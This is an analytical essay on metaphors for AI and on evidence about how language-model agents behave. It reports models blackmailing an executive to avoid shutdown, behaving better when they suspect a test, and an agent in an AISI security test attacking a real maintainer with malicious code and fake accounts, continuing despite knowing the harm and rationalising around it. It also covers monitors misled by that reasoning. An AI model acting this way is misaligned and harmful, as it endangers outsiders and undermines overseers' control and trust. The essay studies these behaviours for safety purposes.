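Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, tested the prediction about discovery. They asked people and language models to solve problems without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. For the circle, the choices were a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The ruler is more closely associated with compasses, but the teapot has a round bottom to trace.

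In a separate task, they asked which object went best with the compass, and the right answer was the ruler. A system that has learned only which things belong together should do well on this task and badly on the one that requires finding a new use for an object.

The participants were 42 children aged 3 to 7, who watched animations of the problems, and 30 adults. The models received the problems as text. Their answers sometimes depended on the order of the three options, so the researchers tried all six orders and averaged the scores.

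| | Which objects go together | Finding a new use |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Picking at random would score 33%, so text-davinci-003 must have preferred the wrong objects, presumably the ones like the ruler. Gopnik's view predicts this. GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months later, is much weaker evidence for her view. It scored 9 points below the children, but the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Its gap with the adults is too large to be due to chance.

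Yiu and colleagues also describe experiments with a virtual machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks, called blickets, were on it. Sometimes one block was enough and sometimes it took a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying things. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models, including ChatGPT, and the models failed to work it out. (Some of them did cite the researchers' own papers on blickets.)

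These results are about models from 2023 and earlier. In ARC-AGI-3, as with the blicket machine, players have to discover the rules by acting, and with suitable software GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person. This makes the old result a poor guide to current models, although the test didn't repeat the study, since it involved neither children nor household objects. Gopnik still defends the contrast in a July 2026 essay, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*.

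### Can a library discover anything?

The prediction that language models don't make discoveries has failed in mathematics. No library held a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture or a proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the Riemann proof among the results of ten days in November. According to *mathematics is not rational really*, the mathematicians Tom Hales and Timothy Gowers both consider an AI the legitimate author of the unit distance result.

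Yiu and colleagues allowed for some novelty from recombining what is already known. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. One could reply that the models, too, only recombined known methods, but settling a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 80 years is a larger step than the inference about ladders.

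Their paper also suggests a better explanation of what went wrong. It contrasts imitation with what it calls truth-seeking, in which a system tries something, sees what happens and changes its beliefs. It counts reinforcement learning, or training by reward, as a step towards truth-seeking, but notes that language models' rewards came from human ratings at the time. Human ratings mostly teach a model what people like. Developers have since added automatic checks to training, which give models a source of correction other than human opinion.

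So Gopnik may have been right that imitation isn't enough for discovery, but wrong to expect language models to remain imitators. The *Science* article still described reinforcement learning as a way of adding human judgement, even though it came out two months after DeepSeek published R1-Zero.

### From card catalogue to epic poem

Shalizi wrote in April 2025 that language models are not planning systems and don't have goals even in the way a thermostat does. He thought worrying that they would become uncontrollable made about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

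The claim that language models have no goals was already doubtful, since Anthropic's researchers had just shown Claude 3.5 Haiku planning its rhymes. It is plainly wrong about agents. A coding agent keeps changing a program until the tests pass, much as a thermostat keeps the heating on until the room is warm enough, so if a thermostat has a goal, the agent has one too.

Farrell and colleagues argue that people see agents where there are none because stories about characters are easier to follow than stories about systems. People talk about states and companies as if they were persons for the same reason. *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, another of Farrell's essays, cites the anthropologist Scott Atran, who thinks that humans evolved to detect agents so readily that they find faces in clouds. This explains how people could be mistaken in seeing language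 models as agents, but it doesn't show that they are, because people also detect agents that are really there.

In late 2026, defenders of the comparison tried to extend it to agents in an essay for the *Economist*. *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, by Shalizi and Farrell (2026), acknowledges that agents have solved major mathematical problems and hacked into websites, which makes people who think of models as parrots uncomfortable. In *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, Farrell (2026) summarises their view that AI is "neither god nor mechanical bird" but something like the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander the Great, expanded to include a vast amount of practical knowledge and able to act out its own story on the world.

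The comparison with epic is much better than the one with the card catalogue. It fits the evidence that misaligned models behave like villains from fiction, and it allows for systems that act. But Homer's songs could lead to conquest only through someone like Alexander, who had an army. A model that can act without such a person is an agent for most practical purposes. Farrell still says that AI isn't an individual intelligence in the making, but that claim is now too vague to test, because he has already accepted the behaviour that might have counted against it.

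In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson loses patience with moves like this. He recalls that sceptics once said agents breaking out of containment and AI solving famous mathematical problems would change their minds. Now that both have happened, he complains of a "neverending shell game" in which they ask for a further sign instead. This is a bit harsh on Farrell and Shalizi, who did change their comparison. But Farrell presents the epic as a development of the card catalogue, and comparing a language model to a card catalogue would not have led anyone to predict that it would hack a website.

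They might have done better to keep to the market metaphor. When a government bans a product, a black market often appears, although no one person set out to create it. Farrell's 2023 essay quotes Shalizi's description of markets and bureaucracies as having no human-like purpose but "an implacable drive" to expand. Such a system can get around an obstacle without having a mind. If language models resemble markets in this respect, the fact that they aren't minds is no reason to think they are safe.

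### Who grades the grain?

Farrell and Shalizi advise studying how a new technology affects relations between people. In *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they suggest asking what information a system throws away and who gains from that.

They give an example from nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators, where farmers sold their crops, then mixed just enough good grain into the poorer grain to sell it all at a higher grade. The farmers suspected someone was robbing them but had trouble explaining how.

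Something similar could happen when a government agency uses a language model to summarise thousands of public comments. The essay cites Daniel Berliner, who argues that such tools are good at finding common themes but bad at picking out the rare comment that raises a new problem. The person who raised that problem is overlooked and may never find out why. Officials can also manipulate the results. If party leaders in China used a model to report on their subordinates, the subordinates could slant the documents used as its input.

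Earlier technologies became safer because people built institutions around them. Farrell and colleagues mention editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance for banks. All of these needed constant revision. For AI, the equivalent task is to work out who deploys a system, who profits from it and who is responsible when it goes wrong.

Good evidence supports the prediction that harms come through institutions. Air Canada's invented refund rule and Deloitte's invented sources did damage because an airline and a consulting firm issued them under their own names. Even a real discovery raises questions about power, and these don't depend on whether the model is a mind. *How should social science think about AI?* (Farrell, 2026) describes a dispute between OpenAI and an outside mathematician who had been working on a major problem. In Farrell's account, OpenAI overtook the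 mathematician by using millions of dollars' worth of computing in a few days, then offered help and credit.

The belief that AI will soon replace human experts can also do harm, even if it is false. A co-author of *AI as social technology* asked somebody close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, whether firing so many expert employees would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to cut most of the jobs anyway.

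This advice is useful whatever language models turn out to be. But it is incomplete for agents, because libel law and deposit insurance deal with damage after it happens, and an agent may do damage that nobody can undo. Editors and peer reviewers are a better precedent, since they check work before it is published. But whoever checks an agent has to consider that it might work around a restriction, and people who think of it as a library are unlikely to look for that.

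### As normal as electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the picture of AI as a new kind of being, but without relying on the library metaphor. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, and objects to treating it as "akin to a separate species". The name has misled people, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a "normal" technology, such as electricity, need not be mundane or predictable.

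Farrell and colleagues think electricity is the wrong comparison because it doesn't organise what people know, and they expect language models to have markedly different effects. But the electricity comparison is vaguer than the card catalogue one, which is an advantage for predicting what a model can do. It is mainly about how a technology affects society and doesn't imply that AI can't prove theorems, so a surprising new ability undermines it less than it undermines the comparison with a card catalogue.

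*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July talk at a machine learning conference, defends the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously. It is less clear how anyone would recognise the discontinuity in time, since he also argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

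## Three incidents with AI agents and the comparisons used to explain them

Most of the comparisons so far came from people thinking about language models in general. People also reach for comparisons when a particular system has just done something alarming. This happened when a search chatbot declared its love for a journalist in 2023, when models resorted to blackmail in laboratory tests in 2025, and when a security test spilled over onto the real internet in 2026. (The chatbot was barely an agent, since it could search the web but do little else.)

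A comparison can appear in every article about an incident without affecting how anyone responds to it. To show that it had an effect, we would need some evidence that it changed what the people in charge decided.

### The chatbot that fell in love

On February 14, 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent about two hours chatting with the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of themselves that people hide, and asked the chatbot about its own. It wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. Later it wrote that its name was Sydney, that it loved Roose, and that he should leave his wife. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot helped him, then went back to writing that it loved him.

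In his column two days later, Roose compared the chatbot to "a moody, manic-depressive teenager" stuck inside a second-rate search engine. He also wrote that he knew it wasn't sentient, and wondered whether it was drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. A moody teenager would be moody with everyone, but a system continuing a story responds to what the other writer contributes, and a question about its dark side strongly prompts a dark story. Roose concluded that false statements were no longer the biggest worry, because such systems might learn to talk people into harmful acts.

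Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the further a user teases the model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. This compares the conversation to a bad drug trip that the user helped cause, and it supports keeping conversations short. On February 17, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

The limit isn't clear evidence of the influence of Scott's metaphor. Microsoft had already written on February 15, before the column came out, that the chatbot could become repetitive or easy to provoke in chats of 15 or more questions, and its stated reason for the limit was that very long chats confused the model. A limit would make sense whether Microsoft thought of the chatbot as a teenager, a novelist or a muddled piece of software, so we can't tell from the decision which comparison it believed. Nobody outside the company could rerun the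 conversation without mentioning the shadow self to see whether the chatbot would still have declared its love.

### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

The second incident was an experiment, so the researchers could change the conditions. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several companies. In the best-known test, the model handled email for an invented company called Summit Bridge, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It read emails showing that the company was changing its strategy, that an executive named Kyle was going to shut the model down that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair, which nobody told the model to use.

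Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The threat of replacement was enough to produce blackmail even when the company's goals matched the model's. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

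The model behaved much worse when it took the situation for real, but this is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that it was only playing a part in an obvious piece of fiction. The researchers did not decide which runs the model would take for real, and whatever led it to write "this is real" may also have led it to blackmail. A character in a thriller believes that the thriller is real, so a model absorbed in the plot might well write both. The two percentages would also fit a model that simply behaves better when it thinks someone is checking.

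### The chimpanzee and the actor

A month later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared this kind of research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming here means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals.

The ape studies began well, and a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for the swan or signed separately for the water and the bird, and one anecdote can't settle which. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. But when Terrace recorded the sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's longer sequences, 16 signs in all, began "Give orange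 me give eat orange" and continued in the same way. Funders soon stopped supporting the ape studies.

Summerfield and colleagues saw the same mistakes in research on scheming. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In other studies, researchers give a model conflicting instructions, such as to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down, and report its wavering as resistance to shutdown. A model might waver just as much, without alarming anyone, if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better.

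Critics of the blackmail study objected that the researchers had closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under heavy pressure, as the researchers acknowledged in the supplementary material. They compared a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. On this view, the actor's performance doesn't predict how he will behave offstage. The comparison supports running better experiments before anyone makes policy based on the old ones.

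The criticism is about half right for Summit Bridge. Anthropic reported rates and included a control condition, so its evidence was stronger than an anecdote like "water bird", and Summerfield and colleagues did say that not every complaint applied to every study. But the story was written to leave few other options, so the 96% rate is very little evidence of how models would behave in ordinary offices. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

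Summerfield and colleagues also answered some objections in advance. One was that models are improving quickly, whereas chimpanzees were not. They replied, "Granted – the comparison breaks down here!" They were less willing to accept that anecdotes are enough evidence when the concern is worst-case behavior. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and we need to see whether it keeps happening.

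Another objection was that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. The researchers answered that this danger is of a different order, because if models are fully compliant, "you can tell them what to do". That answer depends on models being fully compliant. All twelve researchers listed their affiliation as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. A year later, the institute got some unplanned evidence about whether models are fully compliant.

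### Out of the theatre

In July 2026, AISI was giving models, including Claude Mythos 5, a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

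On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the team then reviewed 122 runs and found ten in which agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

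People described the incident in different ways. Scientific American's headline, *AI agents went rogue again*, cast the agents as renegades. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which treats the model as a dangerous tool and its operator as responsible. Waseem Ahmed, an engineer at a security company, told IT Brief UK that "'AI went rogue' misses it". In Ahmed's view, the agent was trying to solve a hard challenge, and deception "emerged as a by-product of chasing that goal".

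Anthropic's own description of the incident changed. In August, the company said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to test agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, it was calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The earlier statement makes the test sound like the problem. The later one uses language we would normally use of a person and puts the fault in the model, so it suggests a different remedy, which is to change how the company trains its models.

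Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made no comparison. He told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring."

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its controls on internet access, set up real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". Precautions chosen on that principle would be the same whether a model was compared to a renegade, a tool or an overeager problem-solver. There is plenty of evidence that people used these comparisons, but none that they changed what AISI did.

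### What happened when the target was real

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. The actor comparison offers an innocent explanation. An actor might stab a stranger who has wandered on stage, thinking the stranger is an extra and the knife is a prop. But that actor would stop as soon as someone explained the mistake.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether Mythos 5 would stop if it had clearer information about the maintainer. When an agent's history grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that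 the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the internet's responses. They ran this test 25 times for each of nine amounts of added information, from none to all 16 pieces. They also interrupted the task at the same point and asked the model about the maintainer.

With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But its conduct stayed the same, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every run. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. They then added a section to the summary that told the model, in capitals, not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

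Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued attacks that they described as harmful when asked. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

The innocent explanation fails for Mythos 5. If the model had attacked only because it mistook the maintainer for a fictional character, the corrections should have stopped it. A direct prohibition did far more to stop it than facts about the victim did. We would expect roughly this from a system whose behavior depends heavily on its instructions and very little on who gets hurt.

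### Other ways to read the replays

The replays were simulations, so their results are hard to interpret for a model that repeatedly claims to be in a simulation. If a model recognized that the responses were invented, it would have been right to conclude that nobody would be harmed. The researchers therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays. In a separate set of simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results were fabricated. Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10%, so a belief that it was in a simulation probably isn't the main explanation for its conduct.

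A defender of the role-play explanation could also say that "the maintainer is real" is part of the story, since a story can describe its victims as real. The replays can't rule this out. But if the model would act the same way in a story and out of it, the maintainer is affected the same way too, and calling the model's conduct a performance gives us no prediction to test.

The summary may partly explain why the model went on with the attack. It described a plan already well under way, and a system trained to continue text may be inclined to continue a plan. However, Claude Opus 5.5 never went on with the attack in the replays, so the summary alone doesn't determine what a model does.

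Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning" as the explanation, meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to finish the task. When they asked models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. The most common was that the maintainer's project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be a bot. Mythos 5 also argued that dates in 2026 showed the environment was artificial, although it really was 2026. It sometimes reasoned that a proper exercise would never allow an attack on an outsider, so the outsider had to be part of the exercise.

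All 15 arguments concluded that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had merely been confused, it should sometimes have made a bad argument that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The split-brain patient with the shovel invented a reason for something he had already done, whereas the model was justifying something it was about to do.

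Motivated reasoning can't be the full explanation, because the model carried out many of its attacks without considering the harm. The researchers suspect that training rewarded any reasoning that led to a finished task, whether or not it was sound. They couldn't check this because they lacked the necessary information about Anthropic's training.

### A hundred other targets

To see whether the incident was a fluke, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, each with a clearly stated target. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else, and looked at the reasons it wrote down when it held back:

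| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
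| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A more capable model with the same habits might not hold back.

OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within their permitted target ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the opposite order from AISI's test. The tests differed, and Astra may have acted more freely in AISI's because it usually concluded that the results were fake. A model's good record in one test is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

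Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also more often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater suspicion of being tested explains the improvement. AISI says its data can't settle the matter, which seems right.

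This work meets many of the demands in *Lessons from a Chimp*. It reports rates, varies one thing at a time and compares several models. (Its first author, Olli Järviniemi, had co-written one of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticised.) Summerfield and colleagues warned against mentalistic terms like "motivated reasoning", but here there is evidence for the term. The bad arguments could have leaned in different directions, but they all lean the same way.

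The incident doesn't quite show scheming as they defined it. Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer to pursue the goal AISI had given it, so only its means were misaligned. The incident does more to undermine their reassurance that you can tell a compliant model what to do. Telling Mythos 5 not to attack worked in only 22 of 25 runs, which is a poor record for a safeguard. But the order was in the summary, and operators normally put such orders in the main instructions, where a model might give them more weight.

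### The insider

By late 2026, companies favoured comparing models to insider threats, which requires no view about whether a model is acting. In security work, an insider threat is someone inside an organisation who could use their access to harm it. Anthropic used the term in the full title of its blackmail study, *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats*, and had in mind a trusted employee who suddenly starts working against the company.

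In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, broadened the idea. He argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*).

The broader version is better because an insider can do harm without malice, by making a mistake or falling for a trick. It avoids a conclusion that the autocomplete metaphor can lead people to draw, that a system without wants is safe. It also covers the coding assistants that Mythos 5 tried to trick, which could have harmed the maintainer they worked for without having any bad aims.

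The comparison suggests the precautions that a bank takes with its staff. Each agent would have access only to what its job requires, and a second person would have to approve anything irreversible. The operator would keep records, watch for unusual activity, and be able to cut off access at once. In 2025, Anthropic recommended requiring human approval for irreversible actions and being careful about what information a model can see. If AISI had limited its agents' access in this way, they could not have reached the maintainer.

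These are good precautions, but the comparison may not have led to them. Engineers were restricting what programs could do long before anyone compared programs to employees. AISI says it introduced its new controls because of the incident. Nadella's remarks show that the head of a large company uses and recommends the comparison, but not that any company has changed its practice because of it.

The comparison with employees also fails on deterrence. Most employees behave well partly because they could lose their jobs or go to prison, but in the Summit Bridge tests, the prospect of replacement set off much of the blackmail.

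Employers interview people to learn about them. Mythos 5 would have interviewed well because it could explain why the attack was wrong, yet it could still carry the attack out. People are hypocrites too, but few would explain that an attack would harm a stranger and then go on with it a minute later.

Reading an agent's visible reasoning as it works is better than interviewing it, but motivated reasoning can mislead a monitor too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, which found that the company's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made it sound acceptable. A monitor therefore has to check the agent's actions against facts from outside that reasoning, such as a list of the systems the agent is allowed to access.

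An employee is also one person, while a company may run thousands of copies of a model, all with the same weaknesses. A rule that two agents must agree therefore gives much less protection if both are copies of the same model. IT Brief UK notes that separate agents in the AISI tests appeared to collaborate by reusing material that others had left in public. Security staff looking for one disgruntled individual could easily miss that.

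Unlike a company that suspects an employee, AISI could repeat the same situation 225 times, with slightly different information, to see what Mythos 5 did. That is how we know that learning about the maintainer made so little difference.

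## Surveys and experiments on whether comparisons change views of risk

Psychologists can test whether a comparison affects readers' conclusions by changing it and leaving the rest of the text alone. AISI did something similar with Mythos 5, rewriting the summary the model worked from and running it again to learn what affected its behaviour. Much of the psychological research is about trust in AI, or about other subjects such as crime, so it bears on fears about AI only indirectly.

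### What people say when nobody suggests a comparison

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like...". They recruited about 1,000 people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped answers with similar meanings into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20.

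The largest groups were tools (10%), brains (10%) and search engines (9%), followed by assistants and robots (8% each). Libraries made up 5%. Hardly anyone in this survey seems to have used the parrot or alien comparisons, which experts have argued over for years. Neither is among the 20 groups, though a few parrots may be counted under mirrors (4%), a group for things that imitate people, or animals (2%), which include a "tame wolf". About a tenth of the answers fitted no group.

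The public and the experts may mean different things by the same word. Barak's genie grants wishes in the least helpful way possible, but the genies in the survey (4%) mostly stand for abilities that seem magical. So we can't tell from a count of metaphors which predictions people draw from them.

Metaphors that likened AI to a person became 34% more common over the period. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less so. A program classified metaphors as human-like or not by estimating whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", as in "He is a teacher". Average scores for warmth rose by 41%, and those for competence fell by 8%. The program calculated these scores by comparing each answer with lists of words that people associate with warmth, coldness and so on. The scores are rough measures.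 For example, the program rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm.

Respondents also reported how much they trusted AI. Age, gender, race, the date and how often people already used AI explained 12% of the variation in their answers. Adding the 20 groups explained another 3%, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence another 6%. The figures for willingness to use AI were slightly lower. Cheng and colleagues write that metaphors and these scores strongly predict both trust and willingness to use AI. That seems too strong, since nearly four-fifths of the variation in trust is unexplained.

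People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, and people who compared it to a god or a brain trusted it more. The researchers note that this correlation doesn't show that the metaphor came first. For example, an illustrator who already distrusts AI companies may call AI a thief for that reason. Trust is also different from a view of risk, since someone can trust a chatbot's recipes and still worry about what an AI agent might do.

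### Crime as a beast

To test whether a metaphor changes people's minds, researchers have to assign people a metaphor. The best-known experiment of this kind is about crime, and Cheng and colleagues cite it as a reason to study metaphors for AI.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both groups saw the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast readers proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the virus readers. Most of the others proposed social reforms, such as better schools.

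These answers fit the idea that people apply inferences about a metaphor's source to its target. In a separate survey about a real beast and a real virus, people wanted to hunt down the beast, and to find out where the virus came from and how to stop it spreading.

In a second experiment, the two versions differed only in the word "beast" or "virus", and the gap was about as large (71% to 54%). Hardly anyone noticed the influence. In the first experiment, only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had affected them most, and most named the statistics. The word had an effect only when it described crime. Thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading about Addison did not change people's proposals.

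Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) then failed to detect the effect in any of the four experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, the largest of which had 1,026 participants. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and in two experiments they also asked for people's views before they read anything. Support for enforcement rose after people read about crime, whichever version they read.

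Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had rated one of the policy options, neighbourhood watch programmes, as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform by 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky rescored that answer, the largest of the four experiments showed the effect after all, at about five percentage points.

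The correction is plausible, but the result depends on it. Under the old scoring, the combined data from both teams showed the opposite pattern, with people who read the virus metaphor apparently favoring enforcement more. A new experiment that offered only two policies, more street patrols or reformed education, is therefore better evidence. In it, 61.0% of people who read the beast metaphor chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor.

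The metaphor probably has an effect, but a small one. In the two-policy experiment, the gap between the metaphors was less than 8 points, compared with nearly 22 between the parties. This conflicts with Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 claim that the metaphor made a bigger difference than being a Democrat or a Republican.

Experiments like these might underestimate the effect of stronger metaphors. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that scholars who analyse political texts typically study more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters test. A shoggoth in a smiley mask is more extreme than a virus, and people who follow AI news have seen it many times.

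### A sentence about the brain

Comparisons with the brain may also benefit from the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience. "The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations", a 2008 paper by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, is the classic test of that appeal. Participants read about psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation. Some explanations included a remark about the brain that added nothing to the logic. People without expertise, including students taking a neuroscience course, found explanations more satisfying with the remark, especially the bad ones, but neuroscientists did not.

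This result has held up better than the one about crime. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the effect again in 2015. In 2016, Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found that irrelevant details from a more basic science also improved people's opinion of explanations in other fields. Robert Michael and colleagues tried to replicate a related claim, that pictures of brains make an article more believable, in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. They reported in 2013 that the pictures had little or no influence.

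None of these experiments was about language models, but they suggest that readers may find the left-hemisphere comparison more convincing than a comparison with the shoppers who praised identical stockings, even though both comparisons support much the same prediction.

### Toddlers and companions

Some experiments have tested comparisons for AI directly. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, had 260 people use a conversational agent after reading a metaphor for it, such as a toddler or an experienced butler. The agent's replies secretly came from people who didn't know which metaphor the user had read. Users rated the agent more highly when the metaphor suggested low competence, presumably because it did better than they expected. But metaphors that suggested high competence made people keener to try the agent.

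A metaphor can therefore have opposite effects before and after someone uses the system. This could also affect risk, because someone who expects a model to act like a parrot and gets a working program from it may be so impressed that they stop checking the code, although the experiment didn't test this.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) comes closer to testing comparisons against each other. It used videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion presentation affected which mental capacities people thought the models had. A second experiment tested whether the presentation also changed how much people relied on a model's answers to factual questions.

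Human-like wording alone seems to have less effect. In 2024, Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and two co-authors showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some with human-like terms and some without. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms. This result is in slight tension with Bender's objections to human-like terms such as "hallucination", though such wording could mislead people about what a machine is without making them trust it more.

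### Five packets for 815 readers

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that even an ordinary verb may encourage people to imagine that a program has a mind. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", "says" presents the program as a speaker. If such wording affects opinions about AI, replacing it throughout a text should change readers' opinions.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Americans with no background in computer science, recruited between January and May 2026. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading a seven- or eight-page packet of articles. After the researchers excluded people who had failed a reading test, 815 remained.

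Two of the five packets were about language models and two were about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. For each technology, one packet used human-like wording and the other gave the same information without it. For example, the human-like packet on language models said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain one said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

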